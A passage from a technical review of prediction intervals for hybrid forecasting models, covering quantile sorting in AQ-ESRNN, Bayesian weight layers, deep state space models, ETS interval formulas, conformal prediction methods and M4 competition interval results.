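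Smyl and colleagues expected that drawing extreme quantiles more often in training would worsen the overall CRPS, but it improved. They chose among seven settings, including the uniform distribution, by CRPS on validation data. They suspect the network's sigmoid and tanh functions explain the improvement. These functions flatten out at extreme values, which weakens the training signal where the quantiles change fastest, and drawing those quantiles more often may compensate. An any-quantile version of N-BEATS, a purely neural forecaster built from feed-forward blocks without such functions, worked well with uniform draws.

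The position of τ in the network also affects accuracy. AQ-ESRNN repeats τ in the input to every layer, and removing it from the middle layers raised the CRPS from 195.9 to 203.7. In N-BEATS, adding τ only in the last block was almost as accurate as adding it in every block (212.5 against 211.2). The earlier blocks then need to run only once for all quantile levels, which avoids most of the computation when a user wants a hundred quantiles.

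The predicted quantiles describe the noise in detail, including any skew or heavy tails, but they don't account for uncertainty in the network's weights. The final forecast for each quantile is the median of the outputs of eight separately trained networks, so disagreement between the networks does not widen the interval.

### Crossing quantiles

A 95% quantile cannot be lower than a 90% quantile, but AQ-ESRNN calculates the two in separate runs, and nothing ensures that they come out in the right order. Forecasters call such a reversal quantile crossing. Suppose that for 6 p.m. tomorrow the network returns a 90% quantile of 1,240 megawatts and a 95% quantile of 1,225. Taken literally, the forecast gives a negative probability to demand between 1,225 and 1,240 megawatts.

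Smyl and colleagues repair this by sorting. For each hour, the program puts the outputs in ascending order and assigns them to the levels in ascending order, which gives 1,225, 1,240 and 1,260. This can only help the total pinball loss. If the forecast at a lower level τ₁ is u, the forecast at a higher level τ₂ is v, and u is greater than v, then swapping them reduces the sum of the two losses by

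(τ₂ − τ₁)(u − v)

In the example, the reduction is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, whatever actual demand turns out to be. (Smyl and colleagues write that sorting ensures that CRPS "never decreases", but they must mean that it never gets worse.)

Without sorting, the CRPS of AQ-ESRNN was 264.2 instead of 195.9, an increase of about 35%. This is large because, by the formula, a small crossing between neighbouring levels adds almost nothing to the score, and even assigning a perfect set of quantiles to the levels at random would only double the expected CRPS. The network's raw outputs must therefore have been badly out of order in many cases. The median was hardly affected, with an average percentage error of 2.35% before sorting and 2.32% after. Sorting made almost no difference to the N-BEATS version, and Smyl and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

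Sorting restores the order but does not calibrate the quantiles. It also makes each bound depend on which other levels the user requests. If the user requests only 0.05 and 0.95, sorting changes nothing unless those two cross, but with a hundred levels, the value assigned to 0.95 may be the network's output for another level. Smyl and colleagues report accuracy for large sets of sorted quantiles, so a user who runs the network for just two levels may get worse bounds.

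One alternative to sorting is to penalize crossing in the training loss, which makes it rarer but does not rule it out. Another is to use a more complex network that guarantees the right order by design.

### Random weights in the last layer

MES-LSTM, the hybrid for COVID-19 cases and deaths, gets its intervals from distributions over weights rather than from learned quantiles. Mathonsi and van Zyl keep the inputs used for point forecasts but replace the final layer of ordinary weights with one that learns a probability distribution for each weight. For example, a weight might have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of a single value of 1.2.

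To forecast, the program draws a value for every weight in this layer, calculates a forecast, and repeats this many times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resulting forecasts form the 95% interval. The smoothing coefficients and the LSTM weights are the same in every draw, so the interval reflects only part of the uncertainty about the parameters.

Training such a layer is a form of approximate Bayesian inference. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, give the usual objective:

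E[log p(D | W)] − KL(q‖p)

The first term is the average log probability of the data D when the weights W are drawn from the learned distribution q, so it favours weights that fit the data. The second measures how far q has moved from p, the distribution assumed before training, and penalises narrowing q without good evidence.

Random weights make training noisy. Programs normally draw one set of weights for a whole batch of examples, because separate sets would take too much memory and computation. All the examples then share the same random deviations from the mean weights, so averaging over the batch does not remove them. Flipout, the technique that Mathonsi and van Zyl use, draws one set of deviations but flips their signs in a different random pattern for each example. If the deviation of a weight with mean 1.2 is 0.3, some examples use 1.5 and others 0.9. The flips are valid if the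 deviations are independent of one another and symmetric around zero. Each update takes about twice as much computation, but in all the networks that Wen and colleagues tested, the gradients were about as stable as with separate draws.

Flipout is therefore a way to train random weights efficiently, and it does not determine how wide an interval should be. Mathonsi and van Zyl cite it as outperforming dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, when they discuss how well different techniques quantify uncertainty. However, the LSTM comparison by Wen and colleagues was about preventing overfitting, not the quality of intervals.

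The interval procedure that Mathonsi and van Zyl describe draws weights and biases (the constants added in each layer) but not observation noise. Each draw gives the average outcome expected if those weights and biases were correct. The percentiles therefore describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so Chatfield would call the range a confidence interval, not a prediction interval.

The following table shows the consequence when the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Weight uncertainty has a standard deviation of 2 with little training data and 0.5 with a lot. The noise and weight uncertainty are both normally distributed, and all the intervals have a nominal level of 95%.

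| Sources included | Interval, little data | Coverage | Interval, much data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | ±3.9 | 53% | ±1.0 | 15% |
| Noise only | ±9.8 | 93% | ±9.8 | 95% |
| Both | ±10.6 | 95% | ±9.8 | 95% |

An interval that leaves out the noise is far too narrow, and more data make it narrower still, because uncertainty about the weights shrinks while the outcomes remain just as variable. ES-dRNN and AQ-ESRNN largely leave out weight uncertainty instead, which is a much smaller mistake in this example, and its effect disappears as the amount of data grows.

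MES-LSTM may be less affected than the table suggests. Cumulative totals of cases and deaths cannot fall, so the noise around their path may be small. The weight distributions may also be wider than the data justify. Mathonsi and van Zyl state that they train the network with mean absolute error. If the interval version uses this loss for the first term of the objective, the loss implies a fixed amount of noise, which may not match the actual errors. Assuming too much noise gives the data less influence on the weights and leaves the weights more uncertain. The intervals could then be wide enough by accident, but their width would depend on the scale of the data and the balance between the objective's two terms.

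Zhu and Laptev show how to include the missing noise. They run a trained network repeatedly with dropout switched on and use the variance of the forecasts to measure weight uncertainty. They then add the average squared error on held-out data as an estimate of σ². MES-LSTM could do something similar by adding a random error to every sampled forecast. In the example with little data, the held-out errors would already include the weight uncertainty, so adding it again would give an interval of ±11.3 with coverage of about 96%. Zhu and Laptev acknowledge that their estimate is conservative. Their method also uses the same σ² for every forecast, although noise may be much greater on a public holiday than on an ordinary day.

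To deal with misspecification, they also apply dropout to the earlier part of the network that compresses the recent history into a short list of numbers. The aim is for unusual histories to produce more variable forecasts. None of the hybrids discussed here has a comparable mechanism.

### A network that sets the parameters of a statistical model

In ES-RNN, the smoothing equations have no random terms, and the network learns the interval bounds from data. *Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues, 2018) keeps a complete statistical model, with random terms, and uses a recurrent network to choose its parameters. Lim and Zohren classify hybrids by this difference and call ES-RNN "non-probabilistic". The label fits ES-RNN's equations but does not account for the networks that Smyl trained to produce intervals.

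A state space model describes a series through hidden quantities, such as level, trend and seasonal effects, that change over time. With a level alone, the model is

lₜ = lₜ₋₁ + gₜεₜ

yₜ = lₜ₋₁ + bₜ + σₜεₜ

Here ε is a random shock from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, g determines how much a shock moves the level, σ is the size of the noise in the observation, and b is an adjustment for known circumstances such as a promotion. *GluonTS* (2019), which presents a forecasting toolkit for Python, calls this a linear innovation model. The first equation becomes simple exponential smoothing with α = g/σ if both equations use the same shock, b is zero, and g and σ are constant. The full version replaces the level with a list of states. For hourly data, Rangapuram and colleagues use 31 states, one for each hour of the day and one for each day of the week.

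The network, an LSTM, reads covariates step by step and returns the parameters for each step, including g and σ. Covariates are facts that are also known for the future, such as the day of the week, the price of a product or the identity of the series. Past values of the series enter only through the Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a mean and a variance for the hidden states and updates both with each observation. The filter also calculates the probability of the observed data, and training adjusts the shared weights to maximize this probability over all the series.

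For the level-only model with constant g and σ, the outcome h steps ahead has variance

P + (h − 1)g² + σ²

where P is the remaining uncertainty about the current level. With P = 0, σ = 5 and g = 1, a 95% interval is ±9.8 for the next step and ±12.7 for eighteen steps ahead, the same as the textbook interval for exponential smoothing with α = 0.2. Early in a series, P might be 9, and the interval for the next step would be ±11.4. Deep state space models can thus widen an interval because the level is uncertain. ES-RNN has no such term, since it treats the level and seasonal factors as exact.

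The model also describes how the errors at different steps are related. Suppose P = 0, the same shock enters both equations, and the user needs a 95% interval for the total of the next twelve steps. A shock in the first step also raises the level for the remaining eleven, so errors accumulate, and the interval is ±75. Combining twelve separate intervals as if their errors were independent would give an interval half as wide. ES-dRNN and AQ-ESRNN provide only separate intervals. With Rangapuram and colleagues' model, the user can calculate the joint distribution exactly, or simulate complete future paths and add up the values in each.

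*Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting* does not test this ability. It reports pinball losses at the 50% and 90% levels, one step at a time, and does not report the coverage of any interval. In the conference's 2018 reviews, one reviewer pointed out that this measure ignores the dependence between steps and asked for an evaluation of whole paths.

The same reviewer asked why the network does not take past observations as inputs. Rangapuram and colleagues argue that leaving them out makes the model more robust to noise and allows for missing values. But for given parameters, the variances in a Kalman filter depend on which observations are available, not on their values. If a series has become erratic in the past month, its forecast interval will therefore be the same width as if the series had been calm, unless a covariate reflects the change. Retraining could raise σ for that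 series, because the network receives the series' identity as an input. ES-dRNN can respond immediately, since its inputs include the past week of data.

This approach also leaves out uncertainty about the weights, because training produces a single set of them. The parameters that determine the interval width can also be hard to learn. Rangapuram and colleagues generated artificial series from known parameters and checked whether the network could recover them. It recovered the average starting states exactly, but the size of the noise and the uncertainty of the starting states were the hardest to recover.

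### Normal errors or free quantiles

Deep state space models assume that errors are normally distributed. The quantile designs don't, but they need more data to locate the bounds. Under the normal assumption, a model needs to estimate only a mean and a standard deviation, and every observation helps with both. Without it, only observations in the tail help much in estimating an extreme quantile. If the errors really are normal, estimating the 97.5% quantile directly takes about 2.4 times as many observations for the same precision as estimating it from the mean and standard deviation. For the 99.9% quantile, it takes about 15 times as many. Training on thousands of series, as in M4, can supply enough observations.

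If a model assumes normal errors and the errors are not normal, more data will not correct the shape of its forecast distribution. Suppose the errors follow a heavy-tailed Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the model estimates their variance perfectly. Its 95% interval covers 95.7% of outcomes, so checking that level alone would suggest that the model is well calibrated. But its 50% interval covers 67%, because most errors are smaller than a normal distribution implies. Its 99.8% interval covers only 98.7%, so outcomes fall outside it more than six times as often as they should.

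Assuming a normal distribution is particularly awkward for sales of slow-moving products. Rangapuram and colleagues tested their model on monthly demand for car parts, where many values are small. If expected demand is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.5, a normal distribution gives a 25% probability to negative demand. A quantile network can learn to place the lower bound at zero and the upper bound far above the median.

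The survey *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) lists the method's reliance on the normal distribution as a major limitation. This distribution is difficult to replace because the Kalman filter's exact calculations depend on it. Rangapuram and colleagues outlined an extension to other distributions, but none of their experiments used it, as two of the reviewers noted.

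## Intervals built from past forecast errors

A forecaster can also build an interval around a point forecast from the errors of earlier forecasts. Exponential smoothing software puts the standard deviation of these errors into a formula to produce the ETS intervals that researchers use as a benchmark for hybrids. Conformal prediction uses the errors directly, without assuming a distribution for them, and can be applied to any forecasting model, including a hybrid.

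### The formulas for exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing moves the level by a fraction α of every one-step error. Let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the one-step errors still to come. By the time of the h-th observation, the earlier errors have moved the level by α times their sum, and the last error counts in full:

yₜ₊ₕ − lₜ = εₕ + α(ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₕ₋₁)

If the one-step errors of simple exponential smoothing are uncorrelated and have standard deviation s, the variance of the forecast error h steps ahead is s²[1 + α²(h − 1)], the textbook formula, where α is the smoothing parameter. With s = 10, α = 0.5 and h = 6, the variance is 100 × 2.25 = 225, so the standard deviation is 15 and the 95% interval is the forecast ± 29.4.

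Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction Intervals for Exponential Smoothing State Space Models*, derive such formulas for several classes of model, and the textbook chapter *Forecasting with ETS models* lists the simplest ones. In a model with Holt's slope, each error also changes the slope by β times its size, and this change is added again at every later step. An error made j steps before the target date therefore shifts the target value by α + βj times its size. In a model with additive seasonality, an error shifts the target value by α + γ times its size if both dates fall in the same season, and by α times its size otherwise. The table gives the half-width of the 95% interval for quarterly data with s = 10, α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2.

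| Model | 1 step ahead | 6 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | 19.6 | 29.4 | 44.9 |
| Level and season | 19.6 | 30.9 | 48.8 |
| Level and slope | 19.6 | 40.6 | 121.5 |

All three intervals start at the same width, but at 18 steps the slope makes the interval 2.7 times as wide. Whether to include a trend matters far more at that horizon than a small error in s.

A few ETS models have no known formula for the interval, so the software simulates thousands of future paths and takes the interval from their percentiles. Chatfield notes that with multiplicative seasonality, intervals are wider near a seasonal peak and do not always widen with the horizon. The same is true of ES-RNN's bounds. Chatfield also warns against the shortcut of multiplying s² by h, which is correct for a random walk, where α = 1, but would give ±48.0 instead of ±29.4 in the example.

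### Why the intervals are too narrow

*Prediction intervals too narrow*, a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, attributes the problem, as Chatfield does, to formulas that leave out uncertainty about the parameters, the model and whether the process behind the data will continue as before.

Suppose the software estimates α as 0.3 when the true value is 0.5. At six steps, the half-width falls from 29.4 to 23.6, and a correctly centred interval of that width covers about 88% of outcomes. The wrong α also makes the forecast less accurate, but it raises the measured one-step errors from 10 to about 10.4, which widens the interval a little. With both effects included, coverage is 89%. The error in width matters more at longer horizons, and at 18 steps it alone would reduce coverage to 83%.

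Estimates of α can also be too high. *Pure Shrinkage Estimator for Exponential Smoothing Models* reports that short samples often produce larger smoothing coefficients than necessary, which makes the forecasts overreact to recent values. In the example, an α of 0.7 would give a half-width of 36.4, enough to cover 98% or 99% of outcomes. The study found that shrinkage, which holds the coefficients down during fitting, improved both the point forecasts and the intervals.

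Coverage can depend strongly on α, as measurements from radiotherapy patients show. *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy* (2026) used the normal distribution to compute 95% intervals for a range of fixed α values. With α = 0.1, coverage was about 88% at a horizon of 5 and 74% at a horizon of 20. With an average that weighted all past values equally, coverage fell from 75% to 39% over the same horizons. With α at 0.4 or more, it was between 98% and 100%. According to the study, such high coverage does not identify the best α, because a larger α widens the interval whether or not the forecast follows the patient's condition more closely.

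Another problem is that software estimates the standard deviation s from in-sample errors, or residuals, which are the differences between the fitted model and the data used to fit it. Like a network's training errors, residuals understate the errors on new data. A seasonal model for monthly data has about 15 parameters, including the starting seasonal factors. If it behaved like a linear regression fitted to five years of data, the residuals would have 75% of the true error variance and the forecast errors on new values would have 125%. A nominal 95% interval would then cover 87%. Dividing the sum of squared residuals by the number of observations minus the number of parameters corrects the residual variance and raises coverage to 92%. The remaining shortfall comes from errors in the estimated parameters, which add to the forecast errors.

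The effect is larger for flexible models. Chatfield describes neural networks fitted to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers. The standard deviation of their errors was typically about twice as large on new data as on the training data, and the ratio was even higher for the more complicated networks. An interval based on the training errors would have covered about 67% of new observations instead of 95%. This is a good reason not to build a hybrid's intervals from its training errors.

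Parameter uncertainty also has a larger effect as the horizon grows. The Hyndsight post simulates 50 values of a random walk whose steps have an average of −2.5 and a standard deviation of 4, then forecasts 40 steps ahead. One R function treats the estimated average step as exact, while another allows for its uncertainty. An error in that estimate accumulates with each step, so after 40 steps the second interval is about 35% wider than the first. The first would contain the actual value only 85% of the time, even though the model is correct.

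The choice of model can be the largest source of forecast uncertainty. Chatfield cites a study that used ten economic models and data up to 1980 to forecast the 1990 oil price. The models often disagreed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Uncertainty about the future given the selected model, which is normally the only part forecasters count, made up about 20% of the total forecast variance. A 95% interval based on that part alone would be less than half as wide as it should be and would cover about 62% of outcomes.

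### Coverage of ETS on competition data

Tests on real series confirm that the shortfall is common. *Confidence intervals. An empirical investigation of the series in the M-competition* examined the 1,001 series from the first of the competitions that led to M4. The share of values outside the intervals was close to the theoretical share during fitting, but for most series, horizons and methods it was much higher in forecasting. The Hyndsight post, drawing on a 2002 article by Hyndman and colleagues, reports that nominal 95% intervals from ETS may cover only 71% to 87% of held-out values.

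The coverage figures in the earlier table suggest that a 95% ETS interval would have covered about 90% of values in the M3 series. Smyl and colleagues also give the share of values beyond each bound of the 90% interval, which should be 5% on each side. For yearly series, 13.6% lay above the interval and 7.3% below it, and for monthly series, 8.6% lay above and 4.3% below. The ETS intervals were therefore too low as well as too narrow, which would happen if many series grew faster than their models allowed. ES-RNN's intervals in M4, by contrast, were too high.

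Smyl and colleagues report that ETS intervals were even narrower and performed worse when they were simulated instead of calculated from the formula. Simulation draws new random errors but keeps the same fitted model and parameters, so it omits the same sources of uncertainty as the formula. The Bayesian LGT models allow for parameter uncertainty, yet their total coverage at the 90% level was barely higher than that of ETS. LGT and ETS also use different equations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of allowing for parameter uncertainty, but it fits Chatfield's view that the choice of model and changes in the world matter more than parameter uncertainty.

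### ES-Cells

Abrami, Aravkin and Kim (2017), in *Time Series Using Exponential Smoothing Cells*, tried to make the interval account for uncertainty about the smoothing coefficients. In ordinary exponential smoothing, one set of coefficients applies to the whole series, so one extreme value can distort the coefficients and every later level. Their method, ES-Cells, estimates the level, slope and seasonal effects separately in overlapping windows, or cells. It minimises absolute errors within each cell, which limits the influence of outliers. A penalty discourages changes between neighbouring cells that the trend and seasonal pattern do not explain.

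The fit leaves two sets of residuals. One contains the differences between the observations and the fitted values. The other contains the unexplained step-to-step changes in the level, slope and seasonal effects, which Abrami and colleagues treat as estimates of the smoothing parameters. To forecast, the program starts from the final state, draws from both sets at every future step, and repeats this 10,000 times. The percentiles of the simulated paths form the interval, which can be asymmetric.

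The name "smoothing parameters" is misleading here. In ordinary exponential smoothing, the corresponding change in the level is α times the latest error, and the standard formula already includes these changes in its term α²(h − 1). Drawing them separately allows the level to move by different amounts at different times, but it does not account for possible error in the estimate of α. To account for that error, a program would draw a possible α and keep it for an entire path, as the Bayesian LGT models do. The changes may also be too small. Each cell uses data from both sides of its date, and the penalty discourages large changes, so the fit tends to smooth away some real movement.

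Abrami and colleagues tested the method on an artificial series and on data about Twitter use. On the Twitter data, its 99% interval was much narrower than that of Holt-Winters, which had treated outliers as part of the pattern. The method's point forecasts were also more accurate. Abrami and colleagues do not report what share of new values fell inside the intervals, so it is unclear whether the narrower ones were calibrated.

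### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction avoids residuals by measuring errors on data that the model has not seen. For a 95% interval, it works as follows:

1. Fit the model to the earlier part of the data and hold out the rest.
2. Forecast each of the n held-out values and record the absolute errors.
3. Sort the errors and take the one in position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add this error to each new point forecast and subtract it to get the two bounds.

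With 39 held-out errors, the position is 0.95 × 40 = 38, so the program uses the second-largest error. If that error is 24 and the next forecast is 102, the interval runs from 78 to 126.

The method assumes that the held-out errors and the new error are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank, from smallest to largest. Among 40 errors, including the new one, it has a 38 in 40 chance of being no larger than the 38th smallest. This holds even if the errors are skewed or the model is poor, although a poor model gets wide intervals.

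A 95% interval needs at least 19 held-out errors. With 19, the position is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the program uses the largest error, and the new error exceeds it with probability 1 in 20. With 18, the position is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There is no 19th error, so only an infinitely wide interval guarantees 95% coverage. Using the largest of 18 errors would still give 94.7% coverage, but with five errors the best possible coverage is 83%. If the forecaster uses signed errors to set each bound separately, with a 2.5% chance of a miss on each side, the minimum rises to 39.

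Even 19 errors give an unreliable interval, because its width depends on a single extreme error. The 95% guarantee is an average over all the samples the forecaster might have drawn. An interval built from one particular sample of 19 has a 14% chance of covering less than 90% of future values. With 199 errors, coverage typically stays within about 1.5 percentage points of 95%.

Forecast errors grow with the horizon, so each horizon needs its own sample of errors, and longer horizons need more data. To collect 19 errors at a horizon of six years, a forecaster must hold out 24 years of data, in addition to the years needed to fit the model. For 18-month forecasts, the forecaster must hold out 36 months. Consecutive forecasts span nearly the same period, so one unusual year affects most of the errors, and the 19 errors contain much less information than 19 independent ones.

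Trends and shocks break the assumption of exchangeability. Suppose a company's sales averaged 100 during the held-out period and have since grown to 150, and forecast errors grow in proportion to sales. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval based on the old errors covers only 81% of new outcomes. Expressing errors as percentages of the level would solve this, but it would not help with a shock that doubles the percentage errors. Coverage would then drop to 67% until the held-out sample included enough data from the new conditions.

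The idea is much older than the term "conformal prediction". Chatfield describes a 1971 proposal by Williams and Goodman to split a series in two, forecast the second part, and refit the model as each observation arrives. They built intervals from the observed percentiles of the errors in forecasting monthly numbers of business telephone lines, with promising results. Forecasters seldom used the method in the following decades, presumably because computers were too slow.

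### Pooling errors across series

Most M4 series are too short for a separate conformal interval at every horizon, but forecasters can pool errors from many series. One held-out forecast for each of the 24,000 quarterly series would provide 24,000 errors. Forecasters could make these errors comparable by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the actual value to the forecast, because this ratio does not depend on the size of the series.

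The guarantee then applies to a series picked at random from the collection. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half the series are calm, with an error standard deviation of 0.01 on this scale, and half are volatile, with 0.10. To cover 95% overall, the common half-width must be about 0.164. This covers 90% of outcomes in the volatile series and practically all of them in the calm ones, whose intervals are eight times wider than necessary. Dividing each error by the past volatility of its own series would reduce this difference.

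Pooling also cannot protect against a shock that affects every series. If all 24,000 errors come from one calm quarter, they don't show how large errors become in a recession. Holding out several periods leaves fewer new starting points for training but samples the errors under more varied conditions.

If a hybrid already outputs bounds, correcting them is better than replacing them with an interval of fixed width. Zhang and Su (2026), in *KReF*, list conformalised quantile regression, a 2019 method, among the available techniques. This method measures how far each held-out value lies outside the trained interval, counting values inside as negative distances. It then moves both bounds outwards by the conformal quantile of these distances, or inwards if the quantile is negative.

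In the earlier quarterly example, ES-RNN output −0.06 and 0.14 for the bounds, which gave an interval from 80.5 to 98.3. If the conformal quantile of the distances were 0.02 on the network's scale, the outputs would become −0.08 and 0.16, widening the interval to 78.9 to 100.3. Volatile series would still have wider intervals than calm ones wherever the network had learned to distinguish them.

Adding the same amount to both sides corrects total coverage but leaves the interval too high if it was too high before. To correct the imbalance that Smyl observed in M4, a forecaster would have to adjust the two bounds separately. The errors needed for this could come from Smyl's backtests, which produced forecasts of held-back values for every series. But Smyl also used the backtests to choose the settings, so these errors are probably somewhat smaller than those on new data. A fair adjustment would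 need a separate held-out period.

### In-sample against out-of-sample errors

Errors on unseen data should be the better guide to future errors, but they take more work to collect and leave less data for fitting. Zaborowski, Lipiecki and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors*, tested whether using them is worthwhile. They selected 14,407 monthly series from M4 with at least 27 years of data, kept the latest 324 months of each, and used the last 12 for testing. They produced point forecasts with three statistical methods: ETS; ARIMA, which predicts from past values and past errors; and Theta, which adds half of a fitted linear trend to simple exponential smoothing.

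For the out-of-sample errors, they fitted each model to the first 72 months, forecast the next month, added that month to the data and fitted the model again. At the start of the test period, this gave 240 errors per series. A single fit to all 312 months gave the in-sample errors. They turned each set into a forecast distribution in four ways:

- Conformal prediction uses the sizes of the errors and places the bounds symmetrically.
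- Historical simulation keeps the signs, so the distribution can be lopsided.
- Quantile regression fits each quantile as a straight-line function of the point forecast.
- GARCH, a model from finance, raises the estimated variance after large errors and lets it decline afterwards.

All four methods used one-step errors, then stretched the distributions for horizons of up to 12 months using the models' own variance formulas. The table shows the average reduction in CRPS, in per cent, compared with the models' default normal distributions.

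| Method | Theta, in | Theta, out | ETS, in | ETS, out | ARIMA, in | ARIMA, out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | 2.56 | 2.33 | 3.14 | 1.79 | 3.67 | 3.37 |
| Historical simulation | 3.10 | 2.58 | 3.25 | 1.76 | 3.52 | 3.15 |
| Quantile regression | 4.59 | 3.48 | 0.52 | 2.30 | 4.53 | 3.91 |
| GARCH | 2.08 | 1.15 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 2.67 | 1.78 |

Every combination improved on the default, and in-sample errors did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was quantile regression with ETS. For most combinations, the advantage of in-sample errors grew with the horizon.

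Fitted errors can still be smaller than new ones, so Zaborowski and colleagues rescaled the in-sample errors using the model's estimate of its forecast variance, which corrects for the number of parameters. The in-sample errors were then needed only for the shape of the distribution, and there were 312 of them, compared with 240 out-of-sample errors. They acknowledge that this difference in sample size may explain part of the result. The earliest out-of-sample errors also came from models that were fitted to only six years of data and were probably less accurate than the one that made the final forecast.

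The result may not carry over to hybrids. A monthly ETS model has fewer than 20 parameters, so with 312 observations its residuals understate new errors by only about 5%. In Chatfield's airline example, the networks' residuals understated them by half. Conformal prediction also loses its coverage guarantee when it uses in-sample errors, because the model was fitted to the past observations but not to the new one.

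Zaborowski and colleagues do not report coverage, and an improvement in CRPS need not bring coverage closer to 95%. They calculated CRPS from 99 quantiles (1% to 99%), so most of the score reflects the middle of the distribution. Results also differed between series, which the average improvement does not show. Only two combinations, historical simulation with in-sample errors and quantile regression with out-of-sample errors, ranked significantly better than the default for all three models.

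In-sample errors have an even clearer advantage in computing time. ETS took 0.45 seconds per series for one fit and 83 seconds for the repeated fits. On a single processor thread, the 48,000 monthly series in M4 would take 6 hours with one fit each and 46 days with repeated fits. The conformal calculation takes about 0.2 milliseconds per series. A company that has saved its past forecasts can skip the repeated fitting because it already has real out-of-sample errors.

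### Adjusting the interval as outcomes arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the interval after every outcome. Zhang and Su give its rule for forecasts h steps ahead:

aₜ = aₜ₋₁ + γ(α − eₜ₋ₕ)

In this formula, α is the intended share of misses (not a smoothing coefficient), a is the share the program currently uses to choose its error quantile, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. The term e equals 1 if the outcome fell outside its interval and 0 otherwise.

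For a 95% interval, α = 0.05. With γ = 0.01, a miss lowers a from 0.05 to 0.0405, so the next interval uses the 95.95% quantile of past errors. Each outcome inside the interval raises a by 0.0005. Nineteen such increases cancel one miss, so a stays steady only when one outcome in 20 is a miss.

This mechanism controls long-run coverage without exchangeability. Adding up the rule over T one-step forecasts shows that the share of misses equals

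α + (a₀ − a_T)/(γT)

If a reaches zero or less, the program issues an infinitely wide interval, which cannot miss, so a cannot fall below about −0.01. Over 1,000 forecasts that start at a = 0.05, at most 5.6% of the intervals therefore miss, whatever happens to the series. An hourly series reaches 1,000 forecasts in six weeks. A monthly series has only 60 forecasts in five years, for which the same bound is 15%. In M4, each entrant submitted a single set of forecasts for each series, so there were no outcomes to adapt to.

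The guarantee applies only to average coverage over time, so the intervals could be too narrow in volatile periods and too wide in calm ones. Long horizons also delay the correction, because an interval for h steps ahead can be checked only after h steps. In Zhang and Su's example of this delay, outcomes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, then suddenly between −2 and 2. The old 90% interval of ±0.9 now covers only 45% of outcomes, and the program has no basis for widening it until the first new outcome arrives.

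Zhang and Su's alternative, KReF, looks for past errors made under similar conditions. It stores the error of each bound once the outcome is known. For a new forecast, it finds the 256 stored cases at similar horizons whose original bounds and recent volatility most closely match the new forecast's. It then shifts each bound separately, using the errors from these cases and from the whole store, with half the weight on each group. If volatile conditions return, KReF can immediately use errors from the last volatile period. The method needs recognisable conditions that recur, and a record long enough to include them.

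They tested KReF on seven public data sets covering electrical transformers, exchange rates, weather and electricity use, with forecasts up to 96 and 720 steps ahead. KReF's average interval scores were 2.5% to 13.7% lower than those of four adaptive methods that rely on feedback. In the 720-step forecasts, its advantage was larger over the last 180 steps than over the first 180, as one would expect if delayed feedback was the problem. The coverage of its 90% intervals differed from 90% by an average of 1.26 percentage points.

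Zhang and Su also applied the correction to PatchTST, a purely neural forecaster that they had trained to output quantiles. Across nine tasks, the average coverage error of its 90% intervals fell from 4.54 to 1.48 percentage points, but the interval score, a measure of overall quality where lower is better, rose by 0.4%. PatchTST had lower interval scores than KReF's own forecasts, so a good forecaster with a calibration step may be a better choice than a simple one with well-calibrated errors.

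Neither of these 2026 studies included ES-RNN. The study that corrected PatchTST is the closer comparison because PatchTST's bounds, like those of ES-RNN, come from a trained network. However, that study used long records with a steady supply of new outcomes. The electricity hybrids also use such data, but for the short yearly and quarterly series in M4, the correction would have to use errors pooled across series.

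## Interval results in the M4 competition

M4 was the first of the M competitions to score prediction intervals, and ES-RNN won both the interval and point forecast parts. Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis (2020), in *A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods*, report that the organisers drew the 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000. The organisers published each series without its latest values, which entrants had to forecast between January and May 2018. More than 50 entries had valid point forecasts, but only 18 included intervals for every series.

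| Frequency | Series | Shortest history | Horizon | Values to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 13 | 6 | 138,000 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 16 | 8 | 192,000 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 42 | 18 | 864,000 |
| Weekly | 359 | 80 | 13 | 4,667 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 93 | 14 | 59,178 |
| Hourly | 414 | 700 | 48 | 19,872 |

The last column adds up to about 1.28 million values, two-thirds of them monthly. However, entrants forecast each series from only one date, so the competition tested their intervals only once per series. In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) tried their own method from successive starting dates and found that its coverage varied more from date to date than they had expected.

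The organisers ranked the intervals by MSIS, the scaled interval score, and the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page notes that they also published the ACD, the distance between coverage and 95%. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) gives overall coverage of 94.8% for ES-RNN and 96.0% for the runner-up. Most methods did much worse, and average coverage across methods was 80% on yearly series, 90% on quarterly, 92% on monthly and 93% on the rest. In an earlier account of the results, *The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers called the top two methods the first they knew of to specify 95% intervals correctly.

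Wang and colleagues list the scores of the five best methods on yearly, quarterly and monthly series. Besides ES-RNN and the ETS benchmark, these are:

- FFORMA, the runner-up, which Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2020) describe in *FFORMA*.
- Card, the entry of Castle and colleagues, which averages two simple statistical forecasts and then refits a richer model to the result.
- GROEC, in which Fiorucci and Louzada (2020) combine Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA.

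The ACD columns are in percentage points.

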